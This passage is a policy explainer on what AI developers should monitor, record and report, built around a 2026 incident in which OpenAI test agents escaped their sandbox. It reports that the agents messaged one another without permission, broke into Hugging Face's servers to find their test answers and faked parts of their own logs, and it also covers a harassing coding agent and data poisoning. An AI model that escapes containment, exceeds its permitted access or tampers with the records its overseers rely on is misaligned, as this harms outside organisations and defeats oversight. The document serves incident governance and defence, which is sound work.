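# Monitoring requirements for AI developers: specifying which incidents to look for and report

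## Why a duty to report depends on a duty to look

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority, or the public, when an AI system has caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator set. Aviation and medicine have had similar schemes for decades, but the legal duties for the most capable AI models are new, mostly dating from 2025 and 2026. These duties share a weakness because a company can report only what it has noticed, and it notices mostly what it has set out to look for. Monitoring requirements address this by obliging a company to watch for certain events or signals and keep records of them, whether or not it later reports them.

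### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in a test environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards it applies to its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet anyway, passed messages to one another without permission and got into other companies' systems to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was affected most. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some of it.

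The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into its infrastructure, that it did not know which model was behind the attack, and that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what happened next. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research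 systems, but nobody then saw a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The later technical report suggests that the team deserved less credit. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate run of agent activity aimed at OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the connection to Hugging Face depended on a comparison with Hugging Face's findings.

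The first signs came in late May, when a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that staff traced it to agents using the message board, and that the people on call let the test continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, cleaned up the affected service and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. At least seven weeks passed between the first observation and when OpenAI understood what its models had done. The company has conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

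OpenAI notified Hugging Face, the owners of other services that its agents had touched, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. Whether any law required it to do so is disputed. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and it allowed three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. It covers events from 26 June to 13 July, so it omits both the signs of late May and the alert of 19 July. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the researchers had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

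Public authorities mostly became involved afterwards. California's attorney general announced an investigation and Alabama's sent a subpoena. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had given OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), by mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

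### The four parts of a requirement

A complete reporting requirement specifies, in order, what the developer must watch, what it must record, what triggers a report, and what the report leads to. If an early step fails, the later ones can't work.

A developer has to look for incidents before it can report them, and the Hugging Face case shows that looking takes more than holding the data. After the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors, refined with hindsight, to review its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had been rising during a training run that fed into the research model. The evidence was in material that it already held. Noticing a problem was not enough either, because the team that noticed the message board in May and the people who ran the response in July had different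 understandings of the situation.

What investigators can establish after an incident depends on the records kept. Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the agents had touched. The two companies then realized from those credentials that they might be investigating the same event. However, Mission Local, drawing on METR's findings, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a reason to keep such logs where the system being logged cannot alter them.

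The trigger is the condition under which a company must report something it has observed. On 27 June, whoever was on call had to decide what an alert meant. A written trigger removes some of that discretion, provided that it depends on facts a company can know at the time. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that current US state laws do not meet this condition. Those laws make reporting depend on contested findings, such as whether a model deceived its developer, even though the purpose of a report is to provide the information needed to make such findings.

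Whether the first three parts are worthwhile depends on what happens after a report is filed. Arnold and Llerena justify mandatory reporting by the gap between what AI companies and governments know about the companies' technology. A report that sits in a state agency with little authority does nothing to close that gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, finds a similar weakness in the EU's system, which doesn't require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

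EU law puts the first three parts into a single sentence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, quotes the requirement that providers of the most powerful models "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The sentence doesn't specify any signal by which a provider would know that an incident was under way. Although "keep track of" sounds like a duty to watch, it applies to information about serious incidents.

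Reformers have also tended to work on the later parts of the chain. GovAI's brief makes seven main recommendations, including that developers report near misses, preserve specified data and submit to independent investigation after serious events. None of the seven lists what developers should look for, though the call for more reliable attribution of agents' actions comes closest. The brief also observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the AI firms' own announcements, a list that does not include mandatory reports. In one of those incidents, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that outside researchers found the takeover and that no monitoring caught it. If that is right, a stricter reporting deadline would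 have made no difference, because a deadline that runs from discovery does not start until the company discovers the incident.

Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company is better off skipping it or doing it badly. Similarly, a law that punishes late reports but sets no requirements for detecting incidents favours the companies that look for them least.

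### Terms, kinds of rule and who writes them

An *incident*, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke limits that its operator had set. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A *hazard* is a condition from which an incident could plausibly arise. For example, if a test environment has a route to the internet that its operator has overlooked, that route is a hazard. If an agent tries the route and a filter stops it, that is a near miss. If the agent gets through, that is an incident, even if nobody outside is harmed. By this definition, OpenAI had an incident in May. Many laws use a different definition. The EU's term "serious incident", as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers only events that lead to listed harms such as death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

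The *developer*, which EU law calls the "provider", builds the AI model or system, and the *deployer* puts it to use. A hospital that runs a chatbot on a model from OpenAI is a deployer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was using its own unreleased model, so there was no outside deployer who might have noticed a problem. *Monitoring* means watching for events and signals and recording them, while *reporting* means sending information about them to someone else.

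Monitoring rules come in three kinds. A *prescriptive requirement* states exactly what to do, as a speed limit does, or a rule that developers must log every attempt by an agent to reach the internet. A *process requirement* obliges the developer to write, follow and update its own monitoring plan, much as a haulage firm might have to keep a safety plan for its drivers. An *outcome-based requirement* states the result and leaves the means open, like a duty to drive safely, or a duty to detect a given share of unauthorised agent actions. Prescriptive requirements are the easiest for inspectors to check, while outcome-based requirements are the least likely to become outdated as technology changes.

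How binding a text is depends on who wrote it. Legislatures write statutes, which bind every company they cover and usually carry penalties. Regulators can make rules with similar force if a statute lets them. Arnold and Llerena want legislatures to grant this power because the events worth reporting will change as the technology does. Without that power, a regulator can publish guidance. The European Commission, for example, says in its guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that this guidance is not binding.

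Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish technical standards that companies can choose to adopt, unless a law or a customer's contract requires them to. Few such standards exist yet for AI incidents. OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models, according to PYMNTS, a business news site that cites Reuters. Developers also write their own safety frameworks and monitoring plans. These are only promises, but *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive practices if it misrepresents how safe its systems are.

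### From public databases to mandatory reports

The first collections of AI incidents were voluntary and public. The AI Incident Database, which the researcher Sean McGregor described in 2021, gathers press accounts of AI failures so that engineers can avoid repeating them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news of such events into incidents and hazards and uses software to summarise them. One entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI made the incident public. Such databases help people spot patterns among known failures, but they can hold only what somebody has already made public.

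Developers made voluntary commitments to test their models and keep safety protocols, and legislators then began turning such promises into law. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits of the leading AI companies. As of July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Later that year Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it codified what the companies had already promised. The law took effect in January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025).

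The EU's AI Office published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025 and spent the first year of the new rules helping companies comply. Its formal powers to investigate and enforce began twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect at the beginning of 2027, with shorter deadlines than California's and essentially the same definition of what to report. The United States still has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Instead, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia made another set of promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, committing to four layers of controls and audits.

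## From a feared harm to a signal that can be observed

Laws on AI incidents mostly name harms, such as a death or a lasting failure of critical infrastructure. The staff who monitor a model see network connections, error messages, complaints and a lot of text. If the regulator leaves developers to connect the two, each will do it differently. Connecting them takes five steps: naming the harm, tracing the events that lead to it, finding a point where someone can observe one of those events, establishing who holds the data, and writing a condition that staff can check against that data.

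### A worked example: an agent in another organisation's system

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got into an outside organisation's systems although nobody had told them to. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

The closest official name for this harm is an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not this affects anyone outside. An action is uninstructed if neither the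 operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal takes over an agent by feeding it hidden commands, the agencies treat what the agent then does as instructed. Unlike the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident, which focuses on the system under attack, this one focuses on the system that acts, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment can cause a control incident without hacking anything.

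The name chosen for a harm affects what to look for. A spy who uses an AI tool to break into a power company may do the same damage as an agent that breaks in unprompted. A monitor can read the spy's requests, but can detect the agent's break-in only as a departure from its task, which requires a record of what the task was. OpenAI had told its agents to break into computers, but only as part of a test, so whether they acted without instruction at Hugging Face depends on the limits their instructions set. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators state the scope and limits of the task in an agent's instructions.

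The events are easiest to trace backwards, from the break-in to the agents' escape onto the internet and then to the messages they exchanged without permission. Sabin describes an even earlier stage, a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Earlier events leave more time to act but are less likely to lead to harm, and most agents that probe their surroundings after a tool fails will never harm another company.

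The connection between the agents' environment and the outside world is a good place to observe the chain. The guidance recommends a strict list of permitted destinations, where possible, and a monitored gateway that any network traffic has to pass through. The gateway then records any attempt to reach an address that is not on the list, and a reviewer can identify the attempt without interpreting the agent's intentions. But the gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so a log with no such attempts could mean that none occurred or that an agent found another way out. The developer therefore needs at least one source of information that does not depend on the gateway.

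That second source matters because a full account of the attack needed evidence from both companies. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, their activity logs and the knowledge of which models were running. Hugging Face had the evidence of harm but could not identify the model behind the attack. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a downloadable model on its own machines. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. For cases like this, the three agencies recommend that developers set up a channel for affected outsiders to contact them.

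The last step is to write the condition, which might read: "An agent connects, or tries to connect, to a system that belongs to another organisation and lies outside the written scope of its task." The developer would record every such event, alert a named person if the agent gained access, and report the access unless the developer could show that someone had instructed the agent to do it. Two engineers reading the same log should agree on whether an event meets this condition. The official definition is harder to apply because engineers could disagree about what counts as "significant" and could need weeks to rule out a hidden attacker. Treating an action as uninstructed until evidence shows otherwise avoids that delay.

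This condition would have required OpenAI to start a record in late May if any of the connections its staff noticed then went to another organisation's system. The alert of 27 June is a harder case because it concerned the agents' message board. A rule about outside systems might not have applied, in which case OpenAI would have needed a second condition for communication over unapproved channels. It is also easy to write a condition that fits an incident after the fact. Agents that browse the web connect to outside systems all day, so a strict condition with a badly drawn scope would give staff too many alerts to review. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts may become harder as AI systems grow.

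### A test on ten real incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether criteria of this kind catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They built a flowchart that sorts incidents by the international response they need. "Escalate" means that countries have to coordinate, "alert" means that sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The flowchart has eight criteria:

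1. **Causation.** Did AI contribute to what happened, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this field, as they may for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
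4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into a recognised category, and is it at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country have effects in another?
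8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The team then applied the flowchart to ten cases. For each, they asked whether the flowchart would have led to escalation, at which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries involved or whether the developer's data was available, to see when the result would change.

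| Incident | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Deepfakes | Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers got into a database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
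| Psychological harm | OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Hostile agent | A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities disrupted a suspected attack in which nobody confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
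| Military targeting | Israel's military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| Unreported warning | OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded mass-produced fake news articles | Escalate |
| Data poisoning | A network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate |

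The flowchart escalated five incidents, produced an alert for two and screened out three. It worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage case, which escalated immediately. The deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated only because the pattern criterion let the team add up many small harms. Even then, the result depended on judgement. Neither case reached level 4 in any category of the detailed severity scale, because no category fits distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. Gomez and colleagues still judge the total harm severe enough to escalate, but an assessor who applied the scale literally could have decided otherwise.

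The study discarded the school shooting because AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. "Discard" here means only that other countries need not act, so a national regulator might still want to hear about a company that ignored such a warning.

The study identifies four design patterns that lead regulators to miss incidents, based on the test and a reading of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. The first is waiting for confirmed harm. Both laws mostly require harm before a report is due, but a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The second is assessing every incident separately. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, but neither AI law has a working equivalent. The third is setting thresholds that nobody can test in practice.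 The fourth is expecting a discrete event when the harm is ongoing, spread across many users and without a clear beginning. Psychological harm from chatbots, for example, crosses borders all the time, so a criterion based on spread would either always be met or have to be ignored. The study instead proposes tolerances, which are limits on how far the rate of a harm may rise before someone must act.

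Ten cases can't represent every kind of AI risk, and other assessors might have made different judgements when using the flowchart. The study acknowledges both limits and recommends exercises with regulators, companies and others to check its results. The team also tested its own flowchart and compared the laws with it on paper, so the study doesn't measure how often the laws fail. All ten cases were already public, so the test can't show how many incidents go unnoticed. The study assesses the rules as they stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face incident.

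### Triggers depend on definitions, and definitions on data

According to Gomez and colleagues, most of these failures arise because triggers depend on definitions, and definitions depend on data. An assessor cannot apply a threshold for severe harm to something that has no agreed category or scale, and a category is of little use if nobody holds the information needed to apply it. When legislators start with the trigger, they tend to set thresholds for harms that already have definitions, such as deaths and property damage. Manipulation and psychological harm then go undetected, however carefully the trigger is worded.

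Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition of an incident also affects what companies monitor, and a developer has little reason to collect data about a harm that no rule mentions. In practice, a regulator will have to go through the five steps more than once. If it finds that nobody holds data on the event it has chosen, it can look for another event in the chain or order someone to start collecting it.

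The data layer has a further problem, which Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry. For most types of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the early signs, and the developer has the least incentive to report them. The developer also often can't tell whether those signs led to harm. A hospital that treats a patient in crisis, or a company that discovers a break-in, can judge the harm but did not see what the model was doing beforehand. Gomez and colleagues use this asymmetry to argue for mandatory reporting, because without it the information about causes and effects may never be combined.

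The argument supports giving developers the main duty to monitor, but not relying on them alone. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns in the study, and pooling every AI developer's data would not have revealed the pattern. Automated monitors miss many incidents even inside a company's own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The US government also hasn't settled who should monitor for what. After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

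### Legal phrases that a developer cannot test

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Developers cannot search their logs directly for such infringements. According to Gomez and colleagues, someone would first have to map all the relevant obligations, decide what counts as infringing each one, and turn those decisions into indicators that appear in a developer's data.

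Suppose an employer uses an AI model to score job applicants, and the model marks women down. EU law forbids sex discrimination in hiring, but whether this employer has broken the law depends on whom it hired, what reasons it had and, in the end, what a court decides. The developer may see only the applications and scores.

A measurable substitute for the infringement would be a sign that it may have occurred. For the hiring model, this could be a gap between women's and men's average scores that exceeds a set size over a set number of applications. The regulator would have to choose one specific right, a quantity that reflects it, a period and a threshold, and make sure that somebody has the figures. Here the employer is more likely to have them than the developer, who may not know the applicants' sex. Any such measure will produce false alarms and miss some infringements, because a gap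 can have a lawful explanation and a biased system can stay below the threshold. Those mistakes matter less if crossing the threshold leads to a report and a closer look, with no presumption of guilt.

"Serious harm to a person's health", another phrase in the EU definition, presents the same difficulty. OpenAI cannot observe illness in ChatGPT users, so its figure for users at risk is a substitute based on signs in their conversations, which it holds. In a published study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic measured what it calls "disempowerment potential". The two measures overlap only partly, so a regulator can't use them to compare the companies or add their numbers together.

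Numerical thresholds are easier to test but can leave large gaps. One threshold in SB 53 is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below it. Gomez and colleagues prefer DORA's graduated measures, which include more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours and a financial impact above €100,000. These measures suit banks, which know who their clients are and when their services are down, but they would suit AI developers less well because an AI agent may harm people who have no relationship with its developer.

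In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) makes a similar objection to the OECD's definition of a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega imagines a developer that learns its system will amplify an attack on a water treatment plant. If nobody on the response team understands water infrastructure, the team would struggle to judge what is plausible. Older safety regimes avoid this problem by listing the events that must be reported. American airlines must report an in-flight fire, and nuclear plants must report that an emergency cooling system has switched on. In 2024, a nuclear operator notified its regulator that a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger.

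*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes another approach, borrowed from epidemiology. It suggests translating terms such as "serious incident" into phases of a harm, from widespread and unmitigated to rare and under control. This could help a regulator track a type of harm over the years and see whether its rules have worked, but an on-call engineer would still not know whether a given alert counts as a serious incident.

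### Where lists of warning signs come from

A regulator that wants to name signals needs a list of things to worry about, and it can start with past incidents. These actually happened, and minor ones may be early signs of worse to come. But public databases omit incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how common a failure is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse such data or compare it over time. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification by technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

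Lists of risk domains can include harms that have not happened yet. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. New failures do not always fit one of them. Gomez and colleagues selected incidents to cover all four and still added cases from what they call novel domains, including data poisoning and settings with many interacting agents. The Hugging Face incident belongs to two domains. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it initially understood the incident primarily as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. A team that files such an event under security will look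 for the security weakness and may not investigate what else the same model is inclined to do.

Experts can also reason from how systems fail, even when there is no precedent. The team chose the stress test's eight criteria from 27 candidates, keeping only those that recurred in several existing frameworks, including rules for public health and finance. This makes the criteria less arbitrary but favours dangers that other industries have already faced. The team considered novelty as a criterion but left it out because it was not sufficient on its own.

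Ortega would have each developer do the analysis before releasing a model. The developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose unacceptable risks, and then report any event that weakens a claim in it. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-specialist attack the electricity grid, and then found a user getting that help, it would have to report the incident. Ortega concedes that a developer could reduce its reporting by claiming less. A government agency could review the cases in advance and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, but this would again rely on the word "unacceptable", which nobody can test.

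Such a case can also include the claim that its list of risks is complete. Any serious failure the developer had not foreseen would contradict that claim, so the developer would have to report it even if no one had described it beforehand. However, deciding whether an event weakens a claim takes more judgement than reading a gateway log, and Ortega does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

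## What developers must watch, record and keep

Once a regulator has chosen a signal, someone has to collect the data and keep it long enough to be useful. The EU has binding monitoring rules for some AI systems and a voluntary code for the most capable models. The US federal government has so far issued only voluntary guidance. All three leave most of the details to developers.

### EU rules for products on the market

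Article 72 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider must set up a post-market monitoring system that actively collects, documents and analyses data on how the product performs throughout its lifetime. This lets the provider check that the product still meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risk.

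Article 72 sets a process requirement. An inspector can check that a plan exists and that the provider follows it, but the article doesn't name any signal the plan must cover. The provider of a hiring model could write a plan that compares men's and women's scores, or one that tracks only errors and complaints, and an inspector couldn't determine from the article alone which plan is adequate.

The Act is more specific about records. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and send the provider relevant information. Six months would have been long enough for OpenAI, which took at least seven weeks to connect its first observations with the break-in at Hugging Face, but it may be too short for a job applicant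 who challenges a biased score in court a year later.

General-purpose models come under separate rules, and developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Measure 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to gathering information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects after release, to judge whether its risks are still acceptable. It lists example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), privacy-preserving logging, and watching software repositories and social media for patterns of use. Signatories must consider the list but don't have to use every method. They must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. Under a separate commitment, they must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

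Article 72 and Measure 3.5 both concern products on the market, but the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not. Other parts of the Code apply before release, but a developer could follow Measure 3.5 fully without watching its own test environments.

### US practices for training and testing

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers this earlier period. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say deployers may also find it useful. Its ten practices cover five stages of handling an incident: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes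 may have occurred over the summer, so the need for the guidance seems clear.

The guidance defines two kinds of event to watch for. In an SI control incident, an agent significantly oversteps its operator's limits without being instructed to. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The policies that set those limits can be "explicit or implicit", which makes monitoring harder because a developer can program a monitor to check written rules, but someone has to judge whether an agent has broken an unwritten one.

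In its press release on the guidance, the NSA (2026) gives a looser definition, covering significant actions that affect the real world and go beyond what the user wanted. The guidance itself doesn't require any effect on an outside party, so it could cover unauthorised messages between agents, such as those on the message board that OpenAI staff found in May, even if they never affected anyone outside. A developer that relied on the press release might decide there was nothing to record.

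Organisations do much of the work of detecting incidents in the preparation stage. NIST, NSA and CISA tell them to establish clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, but leave the choice of indicators to each organisation and list severity scoring as an area for future work. The NSA release offers three examples that could serve as a start: unapproved network activity, sensitive data moving to unauthorised systems, and agents exploiting weaknesses to gain access. A developer would look for the first in network gateway records, the second in storage system records, and the third in login and security records.

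The agencies call their third practice "Monitor for Unexpected Activity". Unexpected activity includes more than forbidden activity, and the term is clear only if operators have written down what they expect. Operators who follow the preparation practices will have done some of this, because those practices include stating the scope of each task, restricting communication between agents to intended channels, and mapping the places where agents could leave information for later. If an agent then writes to a channel that isn't on the map, a reviewer can call this unexpected without working out what the agent was trying to do.

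The fourth practice is to validate and secure the monitors. Validating a monitor means checking that it detects what it should, which a later section discusses. Securing it means making sure that the agents can't interfere with it or its records. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so this risk is more than theoretical.

The fifth practice is collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. The agencies place it in the response stage, but a developer has to arrange the collection long before then, because it can't recover logs that were never kept. The logs also need to be usable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants federal agencies to design their logging around whether they can use the logs during an attack. By that standard, a developer with billions of log entries has poor records if it can't find which agent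 opened a given connection.

Good records also protect the developer's business. Japan's AI Safety Institute notes that existing frameworks for computer incidents don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. Records that trace a problem to one model version or tool let a company switch off only that part. Without them, it may not know how far the problem has spread and may have to suspend far more of its service than necessary.

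The guidance also says operators should write a control policy that sets out how they will respond to alerts in defined scenarios, and build the means to enforce it automatically. After the alert of 27 June, such a policy might have paused OpenAI's test until someone more senior had looked into it. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Their involvement helps only if the information reaches them. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board.

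All of this is voluntary, and developers have concentrated on other defences. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the labs moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

### How monitoring works in practice

Sidhu and colleagues describe a sequence of automated checks for models already in use, each slower and more thorough than the one before. Reports from people are meant to catch problems the checks miss. Suppose an AI assistant that books business travel and can pay with a company card starts buying refundable tickets nobody asked for, to hold seats while it compares prices.

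1. **Real-time filters.** Small, fast classifiers check what goes into the model and what comes out. They have a fraction of a second and little context. Here a filter flags one purchase because the user hadn't confirmed it.
2. **Slower review of flagged cases.** A more expensive classifier reads the whole exchange, which can take minutes or hours. It compares the purchase with the user's instructions and finds that nobody requested it.
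3. **Periodic log analysis.** Every week, another system searches the combined logs. It finds 300 similar purchases, nearly all of them since the last model update. A reviewer who saw only one of these might have dismissed it as a misunderstanding.
4. **Reports from people.** An accountant at a client company notices odd refunds and complains. Some of them relate to purchases that the filter never flagged.

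Each step needs different records. The filter needs only the text it is checking, but the slower review needs the full exchange and the user's instructions. The weekly analysis needs several weeks of logs, marked with the model version. The accountant's complaint is useful only if staff can find the bookings it refers to. A developer that deletes its logs after a day can therefore run the filter and perhaps the slower review, but little else.

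Someone must also sort the alerts, discard the false ones and decide how serious the rest are. Sidhu and colleagues note that the industry has no standard classification for this, so two companies could treat the same event differently. They also find that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although more mature high-risk industries build this into their detection.

In its guidance on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft recommends watching for unusual outputs, changes in classifier confidence, and sudden increases in user reports. A developer can use these signals without knowing in advance what might go wrong. If complaints about the travel assistant suddenly triple, staff have a reason to investigate even if no filter has flagged anything.

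People, rather than automated monitors, can find a large share of incidents. The 38.3% figure in the previous section, which Sidhu and colleagues take from a 2025 study by Yan and others, covers production incidents in generative AI cloud services. These are failures in running a service, not harms caused by a model's behaviour, so a regulator can't use the figure to estimate how many agent break-ins or mental health crises monitors miss. It shows that automated monitoring leaves large gaps even where engineers have long experience and failures are often easy to recognise. Monitors for subtler problems might do worse, although that can't be established from the study.

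Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments because of the volume of data. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, favoured a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems. The passage Johnson quotes from the federal guidance concerns who should test the controls before an organisation uses them, though Johnson presents the guidance as a warning against relying on AI monitors alone.

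### The arithmetic of alerts

It would not work to require developers to report every alert to the authorities and let officials decide what matters. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why.

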